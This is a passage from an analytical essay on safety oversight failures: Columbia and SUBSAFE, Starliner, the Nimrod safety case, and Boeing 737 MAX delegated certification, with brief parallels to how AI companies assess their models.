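The Board thought that the Node 2 date had influenced these decisions. A delay beyond early December would have kept the station's crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and made the date impossible to meet. The evidence is circumstantial, and NASA had tolerated falling foam for about twenty years before the deadline was set. Schedule pressure better explains why NASA flew twice without waiting for the tank project's answer than why so few people were worried.

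### The requests for pictures

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. The next day analysts saw on film that foam had hit the left wing, but they could not see whether it had damaged it. A team of engineers began estimating the damage with a computer model built for much smaller debris. Over the following days, people working on the problem made three separate requests for military pictures of Columbia in orbit. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team, emailed one of the requests.

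According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked colleagues who had a formal requirement for pictures of the shuttle. When nobody came forward, she had the request to the military cancelled on 22 January. Managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to provide that evidence. The Board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, which reversed the usual burden of proof. Robert Lund of Thiokol had described the same reversal after Challenger.

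NASA had handled an earlier strike differently. In December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger, debris hit the shuttle Atlantis, and mission control told the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. Atlantis landed with 707 marks and a missing tile, and its commander believed that only a thick aluminium plate under the gap had prevented a burn-through. Columbia carried no robotic arm in 2003, so pictures taken from outside the shuttle mattered more. Ham and other managers assumed that nobody could repair a damaged wing in orbit. The Board later found that NASA might have been able to send Atlantis to rescue Columbia's crew if it had learned of the hole early enough.

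Safety staff attended the meetings about the strike and said little. The Board attributed this partly to the fact that NASA's safety organizations depended largely on the shuttle programme for their funding. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive a technical requirement, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. Those at Dittemore's meeting could not then have classified the October foam loss as an "action" rather than an anomaly.

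### How SUBSAFE works

The Board took much of this idea from the Navy, whose model NASA was already studying before Columbia was lost. According to the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), a joint team began examining the Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, in August 2002 and issued its first findings that December, four weeks before Columbia's last launch.

SUBSAFE began after the submarine USS Thresher sank on a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst and flooded the engine room. Spray then shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the compressed air needed to empty the ballast tanks. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, workers had tested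 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and 14% fell below standard. If the rest were similar, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

The programme covers only the parts that keep water out of the submarine and those that help the crew recover from flooding. For these parts, the Navy divides authority three ways. The programme manager is responsible for the budget and the delivery date. A separate technical authority sets the requirements and decides which designs and repairs are acceptable. A safety and quality group checks compliance with the requirements and can refuse certification.

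If a shipyard finds a flawed weld a week before a submarine is due to sail, the programme manager can choose the cheapest repair that the technical authority has approved, but cannot decide that the flaw is tolerable. Even if the technical authority accepts a quick repair, the safety group still needs proof that the yard carried it out correctly. The manager can argue with either group, but neither reports to the manager, and the submarine cannot sail as certified until both are satisfied.

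That proof must be "objective quality evidence", meaning a statement of fact based on an observation, measurement or test that someone else can verify. For the weld, this might include the test record for the metal, the welder's qualification and the inspection results. A welder's long experience would not be enough. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, notes that the Navy does not use probabilistic risk estimates to certify a submarine, because they are usually impossible to verify. Neither the tank project's appeal to "experienced practitioners" nor the 99% estimate would have counted as objective quality evidence.

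Workers also have to maintain certification during later repairs. Whenever they open a certified part of the submarine, they record what they disturbed and show that they have restored it. Auditors check each submarine before certification and regularly visit the shipyards to examine their working practices, often bringing staff from other yards. People in the programme take annual training on the loss of Thresher and other past failures.

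The Board compared this with NASA's practice. The shuttle had 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. The Board also looked at Naval Reactors, the Navy organization responsible for submarine reactors. Since 1996, Naval Reactors had trained more than 5,000 people in a seminar on the lessons of Challenger. Senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session.

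SUBSAFE has weakened at times too. Sullivan told Congress that audits and equipment failures in the mid-1980s had raised doubts about the quality of the work, and that the loss of Challenger made a review more urgent. Senior engineers found that success had made people complacent and that some treated the standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy found these problems before it lost a submarine and tightened the programme in response, which may be the best evidence in SUBSAFE's favour.

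### What the Navy's record can prove

By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 21 more since 1963, but it has lost one, USS Scorpion, in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, and NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the programme, says that no certified submarine has been lost.

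The old rate is a poor guide, however, because it includes the primitive submarines of the First World War and the 1920s. Between 1946 and 1963 the Navy lost only three submarines: Cochino to a battery fire in 1949, Stickleback to a collision in 1958, and Thresher in 1963. Only Thresher's loss was clearly of the kind SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. At the same 5% threshold as before, one such loss in 18 years is consistent with an underlying rate as low as one every 350 years. At that rate, even without SUBSAFE, the Navy would have had a better than 80% chance of losing no submarine this way since 1963.

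More detailed evidence also supports the SUBSAFE programme. In 2005 the USS San Francisco struck an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the hull held and the submarine returned to port. However, the programme's record leaves out losses that fall outside its narrow scope. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to the USS Miami in dry dock, and the Navy scrapped the submarine because repairs would have cost too much. The Navy does not count this as a SUBSAFE loss, which is reasonable because the programme was not meant to prevent arson.

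Leveson thinks SUBSAFE works partly because its scope is narrow, since people can keep a short list of requirements strict. The narrow scope also makes the method harder to copy. Engineers have long known what a sound weld looks like, and a submarine class stays in service for decades, so the Navy can write a standard once and enforce it for years. After 22 years of shuttle flights, NASA still did not understand why foam came off the tank. A technical authority could have stopped the shuttle from flying, but could not have told anyone how to fix the foam.

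The Navy is also the only customer for its submarines. It pays for the delay when it holds one in port, and its own sailors could die if it sends an unsafe one to sea. It does not lose business to a competitor during the delay. The shuttle programme had no commercial rival in 2003 either, but it still faced schedule pressure because the White House had made the future of the International Space Station depend on meeting a deadline.

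### Dissent over Starliner

After Columbia, NASA gave engineering and safety officials outside its programmes formal authority over technical requirements. Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station, later put the agency's review under similar strain. The capsule took off with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked.

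NASA (2026) released an independent investigation in February 2026. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier test flights, which carried no crew, and NASA had accepted the risk of further failures. The investigators found that NASA did so without resolving whether the thrusters could get hotter than their tested limits, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Over the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. NASA's administrator, Isaacman (2026), blamed more than thirty scheduled launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" in a memo to staff, *Message from Jared Isaacman*.

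The pressure came from NASA's goal of having two companies able to fly its astronauts, so that a problem with one would not ground them all. This is a safety goal of a kind, but it gave the managers responsible for Starliner a strong reason to want it to fly. Witnesses told the investigators they believed those managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

The investigators interviewed 66 people. Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One compared opposing the majority to "pushing a rock uphill", and others described yelling in meetings. SpaceQ (2026) quotes the finding that leaders at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme came across as "overly risk-tolerant and dismissive of dissenting views". The interviewees were recalling events after they knew how the flight had gone, but they came from several levels of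 the organization.

Even so, those urging caution won the most important argument, and NASA sent Starliner home empty in September 2024. Wilmore and Williams returned the following March in a SpaceX capsule. During Starliner's descent another thruster failed, leaving only one to control movement in one direction. If that one had also failed, a crew aboard would have died. The doubters probably had an easier case to make because NASA had another way to bring the astronauts back.

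NASA did not declare a mishap after the Starliner flight, partly out of concern for the commercial crew programme's reputation, and it first let the programme investigate itself. In February 2026, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman reclassified the flight as a "Type A mishap", the agency's most serious category. He also said he did not want to keep "establishing endless target launch dates". Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reported in September that no astronauts would fly on Starliner until 2028.

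## The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force (RAF) lost Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, on 2 September 2006 during a routine mission over Afghanistan. It had just refuelled in flight when fire broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach. The aircraft exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people aboard.

Quite possibly, nothing on the aircraft had broken. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, refuelling most likely forced fuel out through a valve designed to release it. The fuel ran back along the outside of the fuselage, seeped in through joints and seals, and met a pipe carrying very hot air. The danger was in the layout, which engineers had created in three steps. They fitted the pipe around 1969, added a branch for extra air conditioning around 1979, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment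 around 1989.

Two companies and the Ministry of Defence worked on a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. The safety case should have caught this hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated why it had not and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

### Why Britain relied on safety cases

A safety case sets out claims, the reasoning behind them and the evidence. One claim for the hospital lift might be that the car will not fall if the brake fails. The reasoning would be that a separate device catches it, and the evidence would be that device's test and inspection records. A reader who doubts the conclusion can find the step that seems weak and ask about it.

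Until 1974, British rules on workplace safety mostly prescribed a specific fix for each known danger, usually after an accident. The government could not update these rules as fast as technology changed, so the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 set goals and left companies to show how they met them. The Act did not require safety cases, but high-risk industries widely adopted them. They became compulsory offshore after the oil platform Piper Alpha exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, described a safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". The Ministry of Defence required safety cases for military aircraft from September 2002.

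In principle, a safety case keeps the burden of proof on the people who want to operate the aircraft. NASA's managers had failed to keep that burden on those arguing that the shuttle was safe before the Challenger and Columbia disasters.

### Signing for unread reports

BAE Systems, the defence company responsible for the Nimrod's design, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The ministry's Nimrod project team managed the contract and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his executive summary, which is reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

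At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished its work, although it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of a fire started by the hot-air pipe. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately not told its customer how much was missing.

The customer could have found out by reading BAE's reports. The project team had given the job to a relatively junior official with little supervision, and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed employee to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. In the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

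The project team then judged the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, and Haddon-Cave thought the incident should have been a "wake up call".

BAE's customer and the customer's adviser had the full reports and still signed off, whereas before Challenger a warning had been lost in a summary. An independent adviser adds little protection if nobody checks that the adviser has read the reports.

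The safety case also described the aircraft incorrectly, and the Military Aviation Authority lists several of the errors. It counted a fire detection and suppression system as a safeguard in the compartment where the fire later started, but that compartment had neither. It stated that the hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines were starting, although crews used it throughout the flight. It also relied on insulation that had gaps and was in poor condition in places.

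The Nimrod safety case put the rate of leaks from a fuel coupling at one per million flying hours. The Nimrod fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft were having one a fortnight. If the estimate covered the whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would imply 30 million flying hours a year, or more than 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously.

Mechanics could have corrected much of this. But the operators at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton, gave full access to it.

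### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's main explanation was that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were documenting something they already knew, so they treated the work as a box-ticking exercise.

The 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed. The RAF had lost Nimrods before, one after hitting birds, one in a stall and one after a fire that the crew could not put out. None of these accidents involved fuel spilled during refuelling. But the equipment that made such a spill likely had been permanently fitted only since about 1989, so flights in the 1970s could not show that it was safe.

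There had also been warnings. Crews had seen fuel come out of the valve during refuelling, and the RAF knew that fuel running along the fuselage could get back inside. The fuel had not caught fire on those occasions. Haddon-Cave applied Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" to the way people had come to accept fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* lists "success-engendered optimism" among the causes that the Nimrod disaster shared with Columbia.

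### Haste, cuts and distraction

Haddon-Cave also found that BAE had rushed the work and cut corners. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* quotes the finding that what mattered to BAE's chief airworthiness engineer was an impressive-looking set of reports "on time". The engineer hoped the project would bring BAE more business. This schedule pressure was much weaker than what NASA had faced, because Nimrods were already flying and did not have to wait for the safety case, and BAE had been working on the case since 2001.

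The ministry's problem was mainly money. In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave describes how a 1998 defence review set off years of savings and reorganization. The logistics branch, which supported the Nimrods, had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. A former senior officer said that officers who wanted to get ahead once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget".

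A team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety had warned the ministry at the start, in July 1998, that the Nimrod force was trying to get "a quart out of a pint pot", with too few people and too few working aircraft. Officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The inspectorate and the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF later disappeared in the reorganization.

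These pressures left the people responsible with less attention to give the safety case, though they did not force anyone to sign a bad one on a particular day. George Baber, who led the Nimrod project team, also had to deliver savings, reorganize the team and support operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. Baber told Haddon-Cave of feeling "abandoned" after the ministry removed a level of supervision above Baber's post. Haddon-Cave accepted that the pressures partly explained, but did not excuse, the failures of Baber and a senior colleague.

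The ministry had planned to retire this version of the Nimrod in 2006, but the programme to replace it missed its deadline. Haddon-Cave thought XV230 would probably not have been flying that September without the delay.

Haste helps explain why the work was unfinished in 2004. It explains less well why three organizations treated unfinished work as finished, or why the project team decided that the fatal hazard was tolerable when it returned to the open hazards. More time would probably not have helped people who were already sure of the answer. Their certainty and the time pressure reinforced each other, because a check that everyone expects to find nothing seems an obvious place to save effort.

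### How the companies and the ministry replied

The safety case was wrong about both possible sources of the fuel, a leaking coupling and an overflow, and in either case the hot-air pipe would have started the fire. BAE's first response was that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This was partly right, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, and the RAF's own inquiry thought the two fuel sources equally likely.

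BAE Systems apologized the next day. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company accepted "full responsibility" for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, but did not mention the finding that its staff had misled the customer. Two weeks later BAE's chairman, Dick Olver, answered a question about the disaster by pointing out that Haddon-Cave had interviewed only 19 BAE officials. This account comes from *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009) by Campaign Against Arms Trade, which opposes the company's business.

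QinetiQ asked for time to study the findings. It then suspended, on full pay, the two employees Haddon-Cave had named and appointed a retired High Court judge, Sir Robert Nelson, to investigate. GovConWire (2010) reported in April that the company accepted Nelson's main findings and would create the post of Group Safety Director.

The Ministry of Defence had already conceded in court papers in March 2009 that XV230 "was not airworthy". Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures* also reports that Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth accepted that pursuing savings had weakened the focus on safety in XV230's case.

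### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

In the 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, because they provide a structure for analysing and reducing risks. A written argument can also be checked. Investigators could show that the Nimrod case was wrong about the fire suppression system because somebody had written the claim down.

Whoever writes a safety case usually knows the required conclusion before starting. Haddon-Cave described many safety cases as "self-fulfilling prophesies", whose authors argue that a system is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Someone who has to show that a compartment is safe looks for safeguards and may stop on finding a fire suppression system in the paperwork, while someone trying to work out how it could burn has more reason to go and look at it. AI companies that write risk reports on their own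 models face the same temptation.

Writing a safety case late can weaken it. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, warned in 2008 about the "apologetic safety case", which is written after the design is final. By then, admitting that a fault is unacceptable might force an expensive redesign, so the author explains why each fault is acceptable. Work on the Nimrod safety case began more than 30 years after the aircraft first flew with the RAF.

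A sceptical reader could catch some of this, but Kelly thought that organizations often had too few people who could challenge a safety case, even when they had people who could build one. Long safety cases are also harder to review. Haddon-Cave complained that documents were padded to justify a consultant's invoice or to give them a "thud factor", and that trivial hazards got as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check whether people had followed the process. A former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

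Although these criticisms come largely from failures and so don't measure how often the method works, they show that a completed safety case alone is weak evidence that anyone looked for the worst hazards.

### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that people would start from the risks instead of assuming safety. He recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the danger. In a statement that December, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for an independent airworthiness authority (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*).

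A mechanic with a say in the document would very likely have objected that the fire suppression system did not exist. Bringing the work in-house is a less certain remedy, because the ministry's own team rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave proposed defining a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation" that people are keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable, but its author would still have to confirm something.

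The new name did not last. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator set up after the disaster, still calls the document a safety case and defines it as an argument that an aircraft is safe. Its auditors later found that people often used safety cases to store evidence without connecting it to an argument.

None of the six recommendations on safety cases deals directly with haste. Shorter documents would leave more time for the important hazards, and an independent regulator would be under less pressure to save the project money. But a project team could follow all six recommendations and still run out of time, because they set no minimum time for the work and do not cover what should happen if hazards are still open on the due date.

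A 2016 study for the Authority addressed the problem more directly by recommending that the regulator endorse the safety case at key stages of a programme and again before an aircraft joins the military register. That could protect against haste if the project has to wait for the endorsement and the person giving it has read the reports.

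## Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

No independent regulator had to approve the Nimrod's safety case, but an American airliner cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves its design. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

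Much of what outsiders know about the approval comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. They found that the FAA had handed most of the checking to Boeing's own employees by the end of the certification process.

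### How delegation works

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. It also issues an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft that matches the approved design and is safe to fly. A design fault affects every aircraft of the type, while a factory mistake may affect only one.

Many MAXs did not match their approved design. Two sensors on the fuselage measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, and the design included an alert that told pilots when the readings disagreed. A software error disabled the alert on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 but planned to wait until 2020 to fix it, and had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the first crash. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, later explained that safety rules did not require the alert, but that once it was in the approved design, every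 MAX needed a working one.

Before the FAA issues a type certificate, the manufacturer has to show that its design meets the rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate these findings to qualified people outside the agency, including the manufacturer's employees. One Boeing engineer might design a hydraulic line, and a colleague with FAA authority, also paid by Boeing, might check it against the rules and sign the finding.

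The FAA has relied on such people for more than 50 years. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), fully in place by 2009, under which it authorizes a company to run a unit of them. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), also by Democratic staff, the FAA then moved from supervising individual engineers to overseeing the company's system.

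There is a good case for delegation. The people who best understand a new engine or fuel system usually work for the company that designed it, and the FAA has too few staff to check every detail of every aircraft. A similar shortage motivates proposals for private evaluators of AI. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too. The FAA meant ODA to cover familiar, low-risk items so that its own engineers could concentrate on new or critical ones. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

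Supporters can also cite the safety record. In May 2019 Elwell told foreign regulators that American airlines had made 90 million flights in ten years with one death. That record would be very unlikely if delegation usually produced dangerous designs. The record is weaker evidence about ODA, because airliners fly for decades and most of those flights used designs that regulators had approved before 2009. The FAA has grounded two aircraft it approved under ODA, the Boeing 787 in 2013 after battery fires and the MAX in 2019.

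The obvious objection to delegated certification is the conflict of interest. Richard Kucera, a former GE Aviation engineer, told Senate Commerce Committee staff that he was responsible for testing engines on the FAA's behalf while also having to prepare the same engines to pass.

### Certifying a variant of an older aircraft

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, launched the A320neo, with new engines meant to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that the company would probably design a new small aircraft instead of putting new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. By the end of August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines, the MAX, and had commitments for 496.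 The industry analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated that developing the MAX would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

Boeing could also build on the FAA's 1967 certification of the first 737 by applying for an amended type certificate for the MAX, the twelfth 737 variant. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, the maker of a variant has to show that the changes, and whatever they affect, meet the safety rules. In July 2012 the FAA decided that the MAX was different enough that it had to meet current rules instead of older ones. The FAA could still grant exceptions for parts of the aircraft that the changes did not affect, or where meeting a current rule would add little safety or be impractical.

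One exception concerned cockpit warnings. Since 1982, new airliner designs have commonly had a display that shows pilots what has failed and helps them decide what to deal with first. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing staff acknowledged that the 737's warnings did not meet the current rule. They planned to argue that a new system was impractical, and wanted the finance department's help with "how to structure our cost story". They also wanted the Boeing employees who represented the FAA to support the proposal. The FAA granted the exception. Cost had helped decide which safety standard the MAX had to meet, as the rule on exceptions allowed.

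Training was another expense Boeing wanted to avoid. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 managers rejected an extra airspeed indicator partly because it might have made simulator training necessary.

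Approving a variant by comparing it with its predecessor can be sensible, and AI companies now approve some new models partly this way. The 737 had been in service for decades, and pilots are less likely to make mistakes in a cockpit they know. But the comparison becomes less reliable as changes accumulate, and Boeing's application listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous 737. After the crashes, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the process had dealt well with individual changes but not adequately with their combined effect or what they meant for the crew.

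Experts disagree about whether applying for a new type certificate would have helped. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary asked a wide range of people, and the experts consistently said that a new certificate would not have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let Boeing leave out modern features such as better crew alerts.

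The engineer has a point about the alerts. However, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, was concerned that even for entirely new designs the FAA did not require well-tested methods of predicting how pilots would respond to a failure. Boeing's most damaging assumption was about how pilots would respond, so it could have passed review even if Boeing had applied to certify the MAX as an entirely new design.

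### How MCAS changed during certification

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher on the wing. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to rise, which could lead to a stall, where the wings no longer produce enough lift. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a control surface on the tail, without a command from the pilots. At first Boeing intended it only for extreme manoeuvres.

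In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, which is fast enough to correct a false activation. If pilots need ten seconds, a false activation can destroy the aircraft, and it is very hard to defend a design that lets one bad sensor trigger the software.

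This test gave Boeing a strong reason to run more, although a single test cannot establish how long most crews would take. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about it, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing replied that it was not required to share the documents.

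In June 2013 Boeing staff discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, if they emphasized it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to present it as an addition to an existing system, speed trim, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA supported the plan. In 2015 another employee in that role asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures", meaning the failure of one of the two fuselage sensors that measure angle of attack. Boeing still delivered the MAX with software that relied on one sensor at a time.

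In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speeds so that the MAX would meet the FAA's requirements on stalls. The change meant that MCAS could operate in normal flight. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, approved the redesign. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and FAA officials who did not know about the redesign agreed. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

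Boeing did not reassess MCAS after giving it more power, and did not analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. As with the shuttle, the organization had important facts on record that had not reached the person who signed.

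Three months later, on a test flight, MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to adjust the aircraft. One of the employees who represented the FAA raised concerns about this and about faulty sensor readings, but colleagues, especially Boeing's test pilots, discounted the concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think it was, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. The pilots in both crashes had to fight MCAS in this way.

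The FAA's own test pilots knew by the summer of 2016 that MCAS now worked at lower speeds, according to an audit by the Transportation Department's Inspector General described in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). Boeing had also mentioned the change in briefings, though it played down the significance. But other key FAA staff still did not understand when MCAS would activate or what repeated activations could do.

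They began asking detailed questions in January 2019, after the first crash. The FAA then drafted a report concluding that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

Boeing's belief that pilots could handle a failure was plausible, but the company had no good evidence that an ordinary crew would recognize one within seconds. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain did not record cutting the power in the maintenance log. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots never found the solution.

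### How the checking moved to Boeing

The House committee, citing the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020), reports that in 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks (87%). Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that these included the plans for the flight controls and stabilizer, which covered MCAS.

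Delegating a rising share of the work can be reasonable if the FAA keeps unfamiliar items until its engineers understand the risks, but it handed over MCAS without understanding it. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Gates quotes the audit's finding that because Boeing had not identified MCAS as one, the "FAA did not focus on the system". Boeing therefore influenced which parts of its own work the FAA examined.

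The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 25 engineers and technical project managers, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked on the FAA's behalf. The Inspector General thought the office's engineers faced a culture "driven by the demand to meet certification schedules".

Some of the 1,500 were under pressure too. In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey measured perceptions and was not limited to the MAX, but the Inspector General also documented cases in which Boeing managers pushed for a quick finding that a design met the rules, "without sufficient time to perform a review".

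Senior managers on Boeing's MAX programme kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the first aircraft's power-up in the factory and its first flight. Leverkuhn called the clock an "excitement generator". In 2012 Boeing saved money by cutting 2,000 hours from tests that checked whether changes to the aircraft's electronics had broken anything that worked before. After the first flight, the company rewarded Teal with restricted stock for keeping to the schedule.

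None of this connects a particular deadline to the decisions about MCAS. The clock did not count down to certification, and the 2013 minutes discuss training and certification work rather than a date. Competition with Airbus put pressure on the schedule throughout the programme, but the documents are more direct evidence that Boeing wanted to keep down the cost of approving the MAX and make it easy for existing 737 pilots to fly. Boeing would still have had a reason to play down MCAS if it had had another six months.

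According to the House committee, FAA managers sided with Boeing and overruled the agency's own specialists, who thought that the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection did not meet the rules. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the Senate Commerce Committee that before the 787 entered service, an FAA engineer had warned that its lithium-ion battery could cause an uncontrolled fire because it had no fireproof enclosure. After two batteries caught fire in 2013, the FAA made Boeing add a containment box like the one the engineer had proposed.

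In a draft survey from February 2020, 56% of respondents in the FAA's certification service thought that outsiders had too much influence on the agency and that this was affecting safety. Having the FAA make findings instead of Boeing would not help much if FAA managers then overruled the people who made them.

### A process that was largely followed

In its 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation OIG concluded that Boeing and the FAA had "followed the established certification process". Both had already argued that the certification complied with the regulations. The House committee replied that the regulations needed repair, because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in five months.

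These positions are compatible. The committee acknowledged that some of the Boeing employees who kept information from the FAA had broken no rule. Vaughan observed something similar about NASA's waivers before Challenger. Stricter enforcement, even punishing every violation, would not have brought the ten-second test to the FAA's attention if Boeing really had no duty to report it.

Boeing welcomed the audit's recommendations and promised a company-wide system for managing safety. Fierce Electronics noted that the statement did not mention ODA. Boeing had already made more decisive changes to the aircraft, redesigning MCAS so that it used both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly. In January 2020 the company also recommended the simulator training it had worked hard to avoid. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground.

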